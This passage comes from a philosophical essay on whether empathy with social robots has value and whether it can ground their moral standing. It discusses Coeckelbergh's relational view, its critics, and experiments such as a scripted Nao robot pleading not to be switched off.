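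Cappuccio and colleagues think rob owners are most likely to be corrupted by getting used to power. An obedient robot treats its owner as a master, however unworthy he is, and never questions him. He may come to enjoy this and expect the same from other people. This could happen even to an owner who never damages his robot and would be horrified by the workshop with the hatchet. They even suggest that robot servants might corrupt their owners more than human slaves would, because a slave owner should feel at least indirectly questioned by his slaves.

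They also reply to the point about practical wisdom. An owner who knows that his robot feels nothing can still form bad habits with it, because much of character develops without reflection. They also think wisdom includes having the right feelings as well as the right beliefs. Someone who trained herself to feel nothing for robots might dull her general empathy, so they advise caution in suppressing compassion once it has developed. For example, they suggest that parents who can no longer afford to maintain their child's robot dog might hold a funeral for it.

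This reply raises the question of evidence again. Sparrow focuses on what cruelty reveals about a person, while Cappuccio and colleagues focus mostly on the habits it forms. Researchers could test whether bossing a robot around forms a habit of bossing people around, and that claim needs data even if the habit is described as a vice rather than a harm. Cappuccio and colleagues concede that the empirical evidence is sparse, and they rely instead on a description of how recognition usually works between people.

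The paper also leaves a problem unsolved, as its authors admit. Manufacturers design social robots to seem like persons but sell them as tools. Making the robots less lifelike, as Bryson recommends, would make them less useful as companions. If manufacturers instead encouraged owners to care more about their robots, owners might find it hard to use them for their purpose or throw them away.

Coeckelbergh has complained that virtue arguments of this kind are only about humans. Yet his own 2021 paper, *Should We Treat Teddy Bear 2.0 as a Kantian Dog?*, offers four arguments for giving some robots indirect moral standing under certain conditions. These are based on how people, as social, feeling, playing and doubting beings, relate to robots, so the case for indirect standing is broader than a warning about cruel habits.

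### Empathy that comes too easily

Lanteigne, in *Social Robots and Empathy*, argues that empathising with robots could make people less empathetic toward one another. A manufacturer can program a social robot to satisfy its owner's every wish and share all its owner's opinions. A care robot, for example, could share its owner's religion and never give the owner a reason to think about another faith. Empathising with such a robot takes no effort, and people, who argue and have bad moods, come to seem too complicated by comparison. Lanteigne predicts that owners will feel moral disgust at people who differ from them and will dehumanise them.

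The essay has no data on whether any of this happens. Its argument starts from the claim that hurried online communication is already making people less empathetic. The step about disgust borrows from a hypothesis about the uncanny valley, the revulsion people feel at figures that look almost human. These ideas are only loosely related to the experience of someone who owns a friendly robot. The teachers in Nagoya who kept two robots in their kindergarten had the opposite impression, that the robots made the children more humane.

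A more modest version of the worry is plausible, though. Schmetkamp describes an Aristotelian argument for empathy, which holds that taking up other perspectives trains people's emotions, moral imagination and judgement. The philosopher Richard Rorty similarly argued that novels draw readers out of their egocentric view. A novel can do this because its characters want things the reader doesn't, so a robot that always agrees with its owner doesn't offer the same practice.

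If the trouble is compliance, designers could make a robot that stops responding when its owner is rude, or that insists on finishing its task before starting another. That might address both Lanteigne's worry and the worry about owners who get used to being obeyed, but it might also annoy people enough that they kick the robot.

### Protection without claims

If cruelty to robots carries over to people, then empathy that restrains cruelty has value well beyond a successful interaction. On the causal version of this argument, however, that value is still instrumental. Suppose a weekend course could reliably restore the character of anyone who had spent the week torturing robots. The risk of carry-over would then give someone who took the course every week no reason to stop torturing robots.

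On Sparrow's version he would, because he would have enjoyed the apparent suffering from Monday to Thursday. Good character includes not taking pleasure in such things, and a course can't substitute for that. This is the best case so far for more than instrumental value, but most of that value doesn't belong to empathy with robots. A person who feels nothing for a robot and leaves it alone shows no vice, and one who winces on its behalf shows something good only because she cares about dogs or people.

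None of these arguments implies that the man with the hatchet wronged the Pleo. Cappuccio and colleagues call robots moral patients, but they defend an indirect moral status, since they write that mistreating a robot is bad for the user and that they needn't claim it is bad for the robot. The arguments also don't imply that a robot is a moral agent, and the charge that the Pleos deserved a beating for trying to escape was a joke.

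Indirect status is also easy to lose. If a manufacturer removed the Pleo's whimper and put its computer in a plain grey box, people would probably stop responding to it, and these arguments would give little reason to protect it. That seems acceptable if the machine feels nothing, but it would not be if the machine could suffer, since it would suffer just as much in the grey box. Kant's argument about the dog has the same fault. Most people now think that a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work has wronged the dog, whatever he has done to his own character.

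## A kicked robot dog and a wrecked hitchhiking robot: Coeckelbergh on moral standing

In 2015, designers at the robotics company Boston Dynamics kicked their four-legged robot Spot to show that it could keep its balance. In his 2018 article *Why Care About Robots?*, Coeckelbergh quotes some of the reactions. One person wrote "Poor Spot!", another asked what the robots had ever done to the company, and a third thought that kicking a dog, "even a robot dog, just seems wrong".

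The same year, a robot called hitchBOT was hitchhiking in the United States. About two weeks into the trip, someone in Philadelphia tore off its head and arms. One commenter wrote that America should sit in the corner and think about what it had done to "poor HitchBOT". The people behind the project tweeted as the robot that its trip was over for now but that its love for humans would never fade.

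The anger about hitchBOT is easy to explain without empathy, because the vandals destroyed other people's property and ended a project that relied on the goodwill of strangers. Spot is the harder case. It belonged to the company that kicked it, the kicks had a purpose, and Spot stayed on its feet. Some viewers still felt that somebody had wronged it. (Not all of them felt for it, though. One joked that the robot would remember, and that this was how the robot uprising would start.)

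Coeckelbergh asks whether standard moral theories support these reactions. Moral rules have traditionally protected humans, so kicking a robot breaks none of them. Judged by its consequences, the kick does no harm either, since the robot feels no pain. He thinks the argument about the kicker's character is better, but he complains that it is only about humans. One could also set a lower standard for moral patients, such as the one Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had proposed for moral agents, which is based on how interactive, autonomous and adaptable a system is. Coeckelbergh replies that most people would not find this enough, because a machine that met the standard might still feel nothing.

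Coeckelbergh finds this result unsatisfactory and asks whether empathy with robots must therefore remain unexplained and unjustified. His own account explains this empathy better than it justifies it.

### The usual reasoning

Coeckelbergh blames the way philosophers usually settle questions of moral standing:

1. All entities with property P have moral standing S.
2. This entity has property P.
3. So this entity has moral standing S.

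If the property is consciousness, for example, this reasoning implies that every conscious being has rights. People also use it to deny rights to robots, on the ground that robots aren't conscious. That doesn't follow, because something that isn't conscious could still have rights for another reason. To exclude Spot, the first premise would have to say that only conscious entities have rights. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, states the standard argument in this stronger form, in which robots have no rights because they don't meet a necessary requirement.

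Coeckelbergh doubts both premises. Against the first, he points out that people have often been wrong about who has moral standing, as when they denied it to slaves or animals. Against the second, he says that scientists keep discovering new facts about fish and plants, and that nobody can directly observe how an animal experiences the world.

The doubt about the second premise is weaker for Spot than for a fish. Spot's engineers know what happens inside it when someone kicks it, because they built the sensors that register the tilt and wrote the software that moves the legs. They can't prove that Spot feels nothing, but they have much less reason to suspect feeling in Spot than a biologist has to suspect it in a fish.

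Coeckelbergh's deeper objection is to the whole procedure. He compares it to a dissection, in which the philosopher reduces the entity to the few properties that are supposed to matter and views it from no particular standpoint. This leaves out how people actually meet the entity, in a particular place and with a story attached. People who watched Spot stumble, for example, responded without first listing its properties.

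### Standing as an outcome

Coeckelbergh therefore takes a relational view, on which a robot's moral standing comes out of the ways people deal with it, talk about it and experience it. This reverses the usual view, on which a robot first has or lacks moral standing and people then treat it accordingly.

Coeckelbergh first sketched this view in 2010. Properties still mattered in that version, but only as they appear to people within a relationship. He also borrowed from ecology to call for a "social ecology", in which humans, animals and some robots depend on and adapt to one another, and moral consideration can't be separated from these relations.

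Coeckelbergh suggested comparing how people relate to pigs in the meat industry with how they relate to pets, rather than first asking what kind of animal a pig is. In the same way, a social robot might deserve more consideration than an equally intelligent industrial robot because of its place in people's lives, so there is no general answer to whether robots have moral standing. Consideration also comes in degrees, so people could owe something to a household robot without granting it anything like human rights.

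This makes hitchBOT's case fairly clear. It had a name, it depended on people who gave it lifts, and it appeared to talk to the public. Spot's case is less clear because the engineers related to it as a machine under test, while many viewers related to it as a dog. If standing comes from relations, we need a rule for whose relation counts when they differ, and Coeckelbergh doesn't give one in either version of his argument.

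### Banknotes and riverbanks

Language matters a great deal in Coeckelbergh's account. He takes Darling's experiments with toy robots as evidence that people treat a robot differently depending on how others speak about it. But in her mallet experiment, people given a story about an "object" hesitated at least as long before striking the robot as those given one about Frank, so almost any story may have this effect.

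Coeckelbergh draws on the philosopher John Searle to explain how words could affect moral standing. A banknote is a piece of paper that counts as money because people collectively treat it as money. Moral standing might similarly be a status that a society gives by declaring it. Society has in effect declared that robots are mere things. A viewer who feels sorry for Spot then has an experience that doesn't fit the robot's official status, and has no accepted way to talk about it.

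Searle sharply separates the paper of a banknote from its social meaning. Coeckelbergh doubts that the two can be separated this way, and prefers Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of a word depends on how people use it within a whole way of life. No individual can change that meaning just by deciding to. Someone who calls Spot "he" hasn't given it moral standing, but habits of speech can shift over time. New technology can also change them, since people may find it hard to keep speaking of a machine as a thing if it greets them every morning.

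Coeckelbergh developed the idea further in 2023. According to *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, 2025), he now holds that declarations help create moral status and that people keep re-creating it by acting on it. Similarly, a registrar's words make two people married, and everyone else then treats them as a couple.

The comparison with money fits legal status better than moral standing. Nobody wrongs a piece of paper by refusing to accept it as money. But if a community declared that a child had no moral standing, people who beat the child would still be hurting someone. Most of us think a society can be mistaken about who is a moral patient.

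### Gunkel and the face of the other

The philosopher David Gunkel reaches a similar position starting from Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethics comes before any theory of what exists. On this view, when I meet another person, I have to respond to them before I have worked out what sort of being they are. Levinas had humans in mind, but Gunkel extends the idea to animals and machines, and asks why people count some beings as a "who" and others as a "what".

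Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that they largely agree but differ in emphasis. Gunkel writes about otherness and has attacked the division of the world into persons and things. Coeckelbergh is concerned less with whether machines have moral standing than with what makes it possible to ascribe it, including social relations, language and technology. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, an empirical study of how people judge AI-generated art, also distinguishes Gunkel, who argues for standing directly from the encounter with the robot, from Coeckelbergh, who bases it indirectly on the robot's value to humans. This description of Coeckelbergh relies on his later work on teddy bears and Kant's dog. In 2018 he had called indirect standing "weak" and was looking for an alternative.

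According to the editorial *Should Robots Have Standing?*, Quick argues that people experience empathy and sympathy with a social robot as an ethical encounter, and that the robot is therefore due a minimal level of moral consideration.

The central difficulty in Gunkel's version is that it conflicts with Levinas's idea that the other person has a claim on me before I decide anything. In a passage that *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* quotes, Gunkel writes that moral status depends on how the other appears before us and on how "we decide" to respond. If Spot has a claim of the kind Levinas describes, then people who shrug at the video have failed to answer it, and their decision doesn't settle Spot's status. Their decision can settle it only if Spot had no claim on them before they decided.

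### Machines in distress, in galleries

Coeckelbergh thinks art can loosen fixed ideas about machines. The artist Kris Verdonck has made installations in which machines seem to be in distress, and some appear to be tortured or to die. *La Cour des Miracles*, an installation by Bill Vorn and Louis-Philippe Demers, has metal structures that groan as if in pain. Visitors know that these are machines and may feel for them anyway. Coeckelbergh takes this as a sign that people respond to a "language of suffering" made of movement and sound, even when they would ordinarily call the machine a thing.

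A more recent artwork would suit his argument. At a Tokyo festival in January 2026, Takayuki Todo showed a chained robot dog that charged at the crowd and thrashed about. In The Star's *Japanese artist chains up thrashing robot dog to expose AI fears* (2026), Todo says he wants visitors to consider the dangers of AI but also to feel "pity" for the robot. Domus' *Chained robot dog on show sparks controversy on social media* (2025) reported that a video of an earlier Tokyo showing had spread widely online. Todo says people online have attacked him as a "robot abuser", and he visited the manufacturer in China to apologize for how he had treated its product.

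The chained robot appeared to some visitors as a victim and to others as a threat. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in the Taipei Times (2026), describes the biggest reaction in the room as "Free him". But one visitor quoted by The Star got chills from imagining a real attack, and another thought of a guard dog and found the robot both scary and fascinating. It is easy to describe both responses with a relational account, but harder to judge which of them got the robot right.

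A remote operator also controlled the dog's movements in the installation, so when the dog seemed to struggle for its freedom, a person had chosen to make it struggle. If a visitor felt called on to respond to another being, the only being behind those movements was the operator.

The artists tend to describe the effect as an illusion. Vorn and Demers call it a reflex in which people project their own inner sensations onto the machines. *Dynamics of a Dog on a Leash*, Ars Electronica's festival description of Todo's work, says that the robot's movements trigger empathy although it feels no pain. This is close to the idea that such empathy is a misfire. Coeckelbergh can answer that the works still show how easily people cross the border between humans and machines. They do, but the ease of crossing it doesn't show that the empathy is warranted.

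### What empathy is worth on this view

Coeckelbergh sees empathy as part of how a robot comes to have moral standing, whereas in the strategic argument and the causal argument about character, empathy is valuable for its effects. The people who wrote "Poor Spot!" were already treating Spot as a being that others could wrong, not using their empathy to obtain something. If enough people treat a robot this way for long enough, its place in the moral community may change.

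We can apply the earlier test by asking whether anything would be missing if robots gained moral standing without empathy. Suppose a parliament passed a law to protect robots although nobody felt anything for them. On the model of the banknote, the robots would have a new status. Wittgenstein's model suggests that the law would mean little as long as people still talked about robots as things and treated them that way. But people could also change these habits out of religious belief or politeness, so even on this model empathy is only one of several routes to moral standing.

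Being part of a process also doesn't give something value for its own sake. Votes are an irreplaceable part of how a democracy elects a president, but hardly anyone values them apart from the result. Coeckelbergh has shown that empathy could be more than a tool for successful interactions. To show that it has final value, he would have to add that the relation it helps to create is good in itself.

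Coeckelbergh's argument also depends on which kind of empathy he means. Schmetkamp complains that he never defines the word. In *Artificial companions* he had distinguished empathy as cognition from empathy as feeling, but in the 2018 article he applies the term to brain waves, hesitation with a hammer and comments on a video. An engineer who works out where Spot will put its foot next has some cognitive empathy with it, but this gives Spot no moral standing. Neither would the empathy of a sadist who enjoyed the video. "Poor Spot!" expresses concern, and it seems to be by feeling concern that people treat the robot as a moral patient. The account would therefore be more convincing if it were about sympathy.

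### From how people ascribe standing to how they should

Much of Coeckelbergh's argument describes what people do. He acknowledges this when discussing Darling's experiments, saying that moral standing depends "descriptively" on how people talk. He may well be right. Hardly anyone learns to care about dogs by first studying their nervous systems, and people often find reasons for a moral boundary after they have drawn it.

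But we can't judge whether a belief is justified from how people came to hold it. People learn arithmetic from parents and teachers, in a particular language, but seven times eight is 56 whatever they were taught. Someone could accept everything Coeckelbergh says about how viewers came to feel that Spot mattered and still ask whether Spot matters.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reject how this objection frames the question. They say the usual view derives an "ought" from an "is", because it infers how people ought to treat an entity from what the entity is. In their account, people first respond to another being as one that matters, and then attribute to it the properties that seem to justify their response. They also hold that people can know only how an entity appears to them, not what it is in itself.

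This does happen. Owners who love a robot may start to find signs of feeling in it. But this can't explain every case, because evidence about properties sometimes changes how people respond. Coeckelbergh's own remark about fish is an example. If scientists find that fish feel pain, many people will take that as a reason to treat fish better, including people who had never felt anything for a fish and so aren't inventing a property to defend an attitude they already had.

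Coeckelbergh thinks people should be less certain about the moral standing of any entity, and should examine how their language and culture shape their judgement before they settle on it. This practical conclusion is more modest than a claim that Spot has rights. He accepts that societies will eventually have to decide such questions, but until then he recommends caution, patience and openness, which he describes as virtues of moral thinking itself. Someone could follow this advice without accepting that relations create moral standing, since people who believe that only consciousness matters also have reason to be careful about where they look for it.

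### "Just in case the suffering is real"

Coeckelbergh defends caution against the objection that the suffering in the installations is fake. He asks how sure anyone can be about this, even with humans and animals, and suggests it may be better to respond in ways that help the entity, "just in case the suffering is real".

This seems to bring back the property he wanted to move away from. If relations alone gave a machine its standing, it wouldn't matter whether the suffering was real. The advice makes sense only if real suffering would give people a reason to help the machine, however they related to it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh discuss the philosopher Jeff Sebo's argument that an AI could deserve moral consideration if it were probably sentient, and they classify it as properties-based. By that standard, Coeckelbergh's own appeal to caution is properties-based too.

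Coeckelbergh could reply that he was only arguing from the objector's own premise. A person who dismisses the groaning machine because its pain is fake already thinks that real pain would matter, and Coeckelbergh is pointing out that this person may be wrong that the pain is fake. That reply is fair, but it means the caution can't support the relational view, because someone who had never heard of that view could urge the same caution.

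Caution also has drawbacks, and whether they are worth accepting depends on how likely the suffering is. Müller rejects a broad rule of precaution because nobody can be certain that trees feel nothing, yet he thinks it plainly doesn't follow that people should treat them as if they did. With Spot, such a rule would stop engineers from kicking the robot to test its balance, and a heavy robot that falls over can hurt someone. That is a lot to give up if there is almost no reason to think that Spot feels the kick, whereas people lose very little by not kicking robots for fun.

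### Müller's pencils

Müller also attacks the relational view directly. He reconstructs it as an argument about felt responsibility:

1. If I feel responsibility toward something, it has moral status.
2. I feel responsibility toward robots.
3. So robots have moral status.

Müller then applies the same reasoning to pencils. He likes nice pencils and wants people to treat them with care, so pencils would have moral status, which he finds close to absurd. The argument is no stronger if a whole society worships pencils. Outsiders should respect its customs, but needn't conclude that pencils are moral patients. Nor is it stronger if the pencil lovers have thought carefully and want to feel as they do.

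The joke rests on a charge of relativism. Müller argues that if people's responses create moral status, then no response can be mistaken and moral progress is impossible. A society that denied moral status to some group of people would make it true that they lacked it. Supporters of moral status for robots also couldn't criticise someone who says that robots have no status for him.

Coeckelbergh's best example causes trouble for him here. He says that people were mistaken when they gave slaves no moral standing, which implies that slaves had a standing the dominant practices didn't recognise. This is easy to explain if slaves had standing because they were human beings who could suffer and think, but harder if standing is the outcome of social relations, because the social relations of a slave society denied it to them.

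Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that their view doesn't imply that anything goes. They prefer to call it pluralism, meaning that cultures share some norms but interpret them differently, or relativism in a positive sense, meaning that people have to work out standards together and keep renewing them. They add that moral status becomes a social fact once a community has established it. Only some statements about it make sense within a given language, and an individual can't change it at will, so one person's fondness for pencils can't give pencils moral status.

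This reply deals with the lone pencil lover but not with the pencil-worshipping society, whose customs could be stable. Slavery was a stable social fact too. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that their approach helps people criticise exclusion because it draws attention to who has had the power to decide which beings count. That can expose how slave owners defended their position, but to say that the position was wrong, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh still need a standard from outside the slave owners' community. They might find it in the protests of the slaves, who were also part of the relation. But a slave's protest shows that he minds how others treat him, which is a fact about the slave himself.

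Müller does think that empathy with things deserves attention. He calls the indirect protection that a pencil or a teddy bear gets from the person who cares about it "derived moral status". The idea fits hitchBOT well, since many people had become fond of the robot. It fits Spot less well, because being fond of Spot gives strangers on the internet little say over how a company tests its own machine.

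### Is the view still centred on humans?

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh present their approach as a way to avoid the bias toward humans in Western ethics. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, argues that their approach puts humans back at the centre. If a robot's standing depends on how humans perceive and treat it, then humans decide everyone's standing. Gunkel had objected to Darling's case for protecting robots because it depended on how "we" see things, and Sætra makes the same objection to Gunkel.

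Sætra distinguishes two views that people often call anthropocentrism. The first is that only humans matter, or that they matter far more than anything else, and the second is that things have whatever value humans give them. Relationalists avoid the first, since they are willing to admit robots and rivers to the moral community, but Sætra thinks they hold a new form of the second. He also finds the relations they appeal to oddly one-sided. Philosophers who base animal ethics on relationships usually expect some mutuality, but relationalists don't require anything to happen on the robot's side.

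The robot seal Paro illustrates another of Sætra's points. If my bond with one Paro creates duties, they seem to apply only to that seal, not to an identical one next door. If I owe something to every Paro because people can bond with them, my duty depends on a feature that all Paros share. Sætra concludes that the relational view is really a properties-based view. How people relate to a thing depends on what it is like, and designers give social robots the features that make people relate to them.

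Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never wanted to do without properties and only changed what properties do. In their view, the properties that matter are those that appear to people within a relationship. They also suggest that the properties-based view may be relationalism in disguise, because people decide who matters and find the properties afterwards. This answers the claim that they have contradicted themselves, but it doesn't remove Sætra's practical worry, because a manufacturer can still design how a robot appears.

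Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's 2025 chapter has no direct reply to the charge that their view centres on humans. They write that humans "need not be the moral reference point", but also that moral standing depends on human subjectivity in important ways. They could find a reply in Sætra's own article, where Sætra accepts that anthropocentrism isn't always bad. People can only judge from a human point of view, but that doesn't mean they judge only in favour of human interests. If Gunkel and Coeckelbergh accepted this weaker kind of human-centredness, they would have to claim a less radical break with older theories.

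Sætra's last objection resembles the one about pencils. In the film *Cast Away*, a man stranded on an island becomes attached to a volleyball. If felt relations create standing, the volleyball seems to have some, and so does a child's security blanket. Someone then has to decide which relationships count. *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity* (Liu and Wang, 2026) proposes continuity as the standard. If that means the relationship must last, it would exclude the viewers who felt sorry for Spot for the length of a video, but perhaps not the castaway. Coeckelbergh could add that a lone man's feelings aren't yet a social practice. That would exclude the volleyball, but it would also make standing depend on how many people share the attachment.

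### What the view does to human status

The relational view is also meant to apply to people. It is attractive there because basing moral standing on properties such as rationality seems to exclude infants and people with severe dementia, and few people want the standing of either group to depend on a test. Some philosophers therefore hold that human moral status comes from the practices through which people learn to respect one another.

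*Dangerous liaisons* (2025), an article on social AI and human moral status, argues that such AI poses a problem for this idea. People often make mistakes in how they relate to others morally, and social AI makes these mistakes more likely because designers deliberately give it traits and ways of interacting that would matter morally in a human or an animal. If people can't take these interactions at face value, they need further grounds for judging whether they ascribe moral status properly in a given relation.

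Thorbecke worries about the same power, suggesting in the Taipei Times that designers, companies and authorities could use people's feelings for robots to make them less afraid and less sceptical. She cites Dutch researchers who found that people felt safer around robot dogs whose posture and movements seemed submissive. If a robot's moral standing depends on how it appears to people, a company could raise its robot dog's standing by making it cower, and a Pleo housed in a plain grey box would lose both its standing and its indirect protection.

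The danger for humans is that some people are hard to relate to. A withdrawn, rude man whom all his neighbours dislike could get less sympathy than a charming robot. His rights are supposed to protect him in just this situation. The distance that Coeckelbergh complains about is useful here, because a judge can protect the man knowing only that he is a person.

A follower of Levinas would say that this misreads the view. The stranger's claim on me doesn't depend on whether I like him, so he is exactly the person the view protects. Coeckelbergh could add that he never recommends taking appearances at face value. He wants people to examine how they came to ascribe standing, which could include examining what a company did to make its robot look helpless. Both replies help, but once people ask whether the robot's appearance misleads them, they are asking whether anything lies behind it. The "further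 grounds" that *Dangerous liaisons* calls for would then probably have to include facts about what the robot can feel.

### Using both approaches

If neither approach works well alone, one response is to combine them. Sætra notes that Joshua Gellers, who is sympathetic to the relational view, accepts that it needs to draw partly on properties. In 2010 Coeckelbergh was wary of combining them. He objected to the philosopher Mary Anne Warren's use of both relations and properties as criteria of moral status, because he thought the two rested on different views of society and would conflict.

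Paul Showler proposes using both approaches for different purposes. That may avoid the difficulty, since nobody has to combine properties and relations into a single score. A laboratory deciding whether it may build a robot with something like pain needs to know what the machine could feel, which it can't learn from the public's affection. A nursing home that wants to take away a resident's robot seal can be fairly sure that the seal feels nothing and still need to understand what the seal has become for her, how she talks about it and what she would take its removal to mean.

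On this division, empathy is useful evidence in the nursing home but poor evidence in the laboratory. Coeckelbergh could also keep much of what he says about language and encounters, but not his claim that moral standing always results from them. The two approaches could still conflict over a single robot, and then people would have to choose between them. If engineers discovered that a robot nobody liked could feel pain, people's dislike of it would not justify kicking it.

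## A robot that asks not to be switched off: can empathy show who counts morally?

Unlike Spot, which couldn't tell viewers whether it minded the kick, a robot that talks can object, and that might seem to settle the matter. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested how people respond when a robot objects to being switched off. They told 85 participants, nearly all students, that they were helping to improve Nao, a humanoid robot. Each participant spent about ten minutes alone with it, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. Nao joked and talked about itself with some participants, claiming for example to have eaten a pizza as big as it was. With the others, it only recorded their answers and moved on. An experimenter in another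 room chose its lines from a script.

Afterwards the experimenter announced over a loudspeaker that the computer needed time to save the data, and that the participant could switch Nao off if they liked. Nao begged 43 of the participants not to, saying, "I am scared that it will not brighten up again." Thirteen of them left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. Nao's earlier friendliness made no significant difference to this choice.

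The 14 people who left Nao on gave their reasons, and some gave several. Eight felt sorry for it, which is sympathy. Six didn't want to act against its will. Others thought they had a free choice, wondered whether Nao would go on talking, or feared doing something wrong.

Horstmann and colleagues also timed how long people waited before they tried to switch Nao off.

| Average wait | Nao pleaded | Nao did not plead |
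| --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly Nao | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Businesslike Nao | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

The researchers had expected people to hesitate longest over the friendly robot. They suggest that the plea clashed with people's impression of the businesslike one, so people needed time to make sense of it. Waits in that group also varied widely, so a few very slow people may account for much of the average. If the researchers' explanation is right, a long wait can be a sign of puzzlement, which is a reason to be cautious about the waiting times in the mallet experiment too.

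Thirty people switched Nao off despite the plea, but they may still have felt something for it. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Bartneck and colleagues told people to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks. Everyone went up to the maximum voltage, although they showed compassion for the robot and were uncomfortable. In a 2007 study, Bartneck and colleagues asked people to switch a robot off after playing a cooperative game with it. People hesitated about three times as long if the robot had made intelligent and agreeable suggestions. The researchers thought people hesitate when they perceive a robot as alive, but didn't test the effect of a plea.

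### Robovie in the closet and Robovie as referee

Two studies from 2012 by Peter Kahn and colleagues used a humanoid robot called Robovie. In *"Robovie, you'll have to go into the closet now"*, 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spent 15 minutes with it. Then an experimenter interrupted Robovie's turn in a game and put it in a closet, despite its objections. In interviews, most of the children said Robovie was intelligent and had feelings. They thought it deserved fair treatment and that people shouldn't harm it psychologically. But they thought people could buy and sell it, and that it had no right to vote or to be paid for its work. The 15-year-olds were less inclined than the younger children to attribute a mind and moral claims to Robovie.

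In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?*, 40 undergraduates played a game for a 20-dollar prize. Robovie, the humanoid robot, misjudged their performance and told them they hadn't won. In interviews, 65 per cent held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. On average, they held it less accountable than they would a person, but more than they would a vending machine.

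The children treated Robovie as a limited moral patient, and the students treated it as a limited moral agent. People can make either judgement without the other. A student can blame Robovie for the lost prize without thinking it would mind the closet, and a child can want it let out without thinking anyone could blame it for cheating. However, different people answered different questions in the two studies, so the results don't show that anyone gave Robovie one status while denying it the other. The children did distinguish between the things they might owe it. They wanted to protect it from harm but accepted that someone could own it, much as most people think about a pet.

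### Could empathy be evidence?

Feelings sometimes carry information. A woman may sense that her dog is in pain before she can say what has changed in the way it walks, and she may often be right. If empathy with robots worked like this, it would help people find out which robots can be wronged, and this value wouldn't depend on smooth interactions or good character.

How much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Let M be the hypothesis that Nao minds when someone switches it off, and E the fact that people feel sorry for it. Then:

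odds of M after learning E = odds of M before × P(E given M) / P(E given not-M)

With the dog, the ratio on the right is high because its owner seldom has this feeling when the dog is well. With Nao, the ratio is close to 1 because the researchers wrote the plea, which would have sounded just as frightened whether or not Nao minded anything. Someone who started with odds of one to a thousand that Nao minded should keep those odds, however sorry people felt.

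The response to Nao also varied with the person. Among people with strongly negative attitudes to robots, the plea made no detectable difference to how long they waited to switch the robot off, although they met the same robot with the same script. Their attitudes may have made them less likely to believe that the robot minded, or less likely to care if it did. We can't tell which from the waiting times, because no robot in the study really minded.

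Even the dog owner's worry has a further limit as evidence. It is a response to how the dog moves, so a vet who has already measured the limp learns little from it. Empathy is most useful here when it makes people notice something they would have missed. That is a good reason to have empathy, but it makes empathy valuable as a means. Someone who only wanted to know which robots suffer would not need empathy if a scanner could reliably show this.

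### Danaher's ethical behaviourism

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, thinks that behaviour is good enough evidence of moral status. He calls his view ethical behaviourism, and his argument is roughly this:

1. If a robot consistently behaves much like a being that most people agree has significant moral status, people should give the robot the same status.
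2. Robots can consistently behave much like such a being.
3. So there can be robots to which people should give significant moral status.

Danaher accepts that sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain, may be what ultimately makes a being matter morally. But nobody can observe sentience directly, so he treats behaviour as evidence of it. People infer from a dog's yelping and recoiling that it feels pain, and he thinks consistency requires them to infer the same about a robot that behaves that way. Anyone who refuses must reconsider whether yelping is good evidence in the dog's case. They could look for a better standard, but he expects it to be some other pattern of behaviour, which a robot could also match.

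Danaher's view differs from the relational view, although *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* discusses both as forms of "minimalism" about moral status. He thinks a robot could in principle have a hidden inner life that matters however people relate to it, and that people find out about this inner life through the robot's behaviour.

In one of Danaher's examples, a person learns that their spouse of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based biology. The spouse is as loving as ever, and it would be remarkably cruel to conclude that they no longer counted morally. The example is persuasive against the idea that only flesh and blood can matter, but it is less useful for robots, because nobody built the alien to act like a loving spouse.

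Nao wouldn't qualify on this view, because one frightened sentence is not a consistent pattern. Danaher imagines a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. If you see him jumping up and down in the street the next day, you have good reason to think he was pretending. Similarly, a participant could have asked Nao what it was like the last time someone switched it off, and watched how it behaved over several weeks. Danaher warns that people too lazy to make such checks may jump to conclusions about robots. His view therefore gives sympathy no special authority, because people can feel it long before they have checked anything.

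### When someone designed the behaviour to look like pain

Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, argues that ethical behaviourism relies on inference to the best explanation. When someone hits a dog and it screams and shrinks away, the best explanation is that it feels pain. When a robot dog reacts the same way, Smids finds it far more plausible that its designers made it simulate pain. Nobody knows how to build a robot that feels pain, and doing so would add nothing to its outward performance. The robot also lacks the nervous system and shared evolutionary history that support the inference in the dog's case.

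Danaher had already considered a similar objection from the philosopher Michael Hauskeller. Danaher replied that breeders design animals and people may soon design children through genetic engineering, but a designed child would deserve the same moral status as any other. Smids answers that the objection is about what we can learn from a particular design, not whether designed beings can have moral status. I think Smids is right. An engineer who links a recorded scream to a pressure sensor gives us a reason to doubt that the robot's scream expresses pain, whereas parents who choose their daughter's eye colour give us no reason to doubt hers.

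Danaher also replies to the charge that robots deceive people. He argues that behaviour is our only evidence of an inner life, so we can't call a robot's consistent performance fake just because we suspect it has no inner life, and only further behaviour could show that it was fake. But someone who discovers that an experimenter chose Nao's lines from a script has learned something important without seeing Nao do anything new.

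Danaher could accommodate this. He counts brain activity as behaviour in a broad sense because scientists can observe it, so he could count a robot's software too. The script would then be part of the behavioural evidence. This would save the theory, but he could no longer claim that what goes on inside the robot doesn't matter, and his view would differ little from Smids's.

Knowing how a robot works inside can also support the case that it counts morally. Smids describes experiments by Kevin Warwick, who grew networks of rat neurons and connected them to a robot. Such a robot might only drive around, but if its network were as large and complex as a human brain, its biology would be a reason to suspect consciousness. Smids also imagines a robot that searches for food like a hamster, roars like a lion when someone hits it and wags its tail like a dog. It is hard to compare with any single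 animal, but if a robot dog with the same processor could suffer, this robot presumably could too.

### The "experiencing Other"

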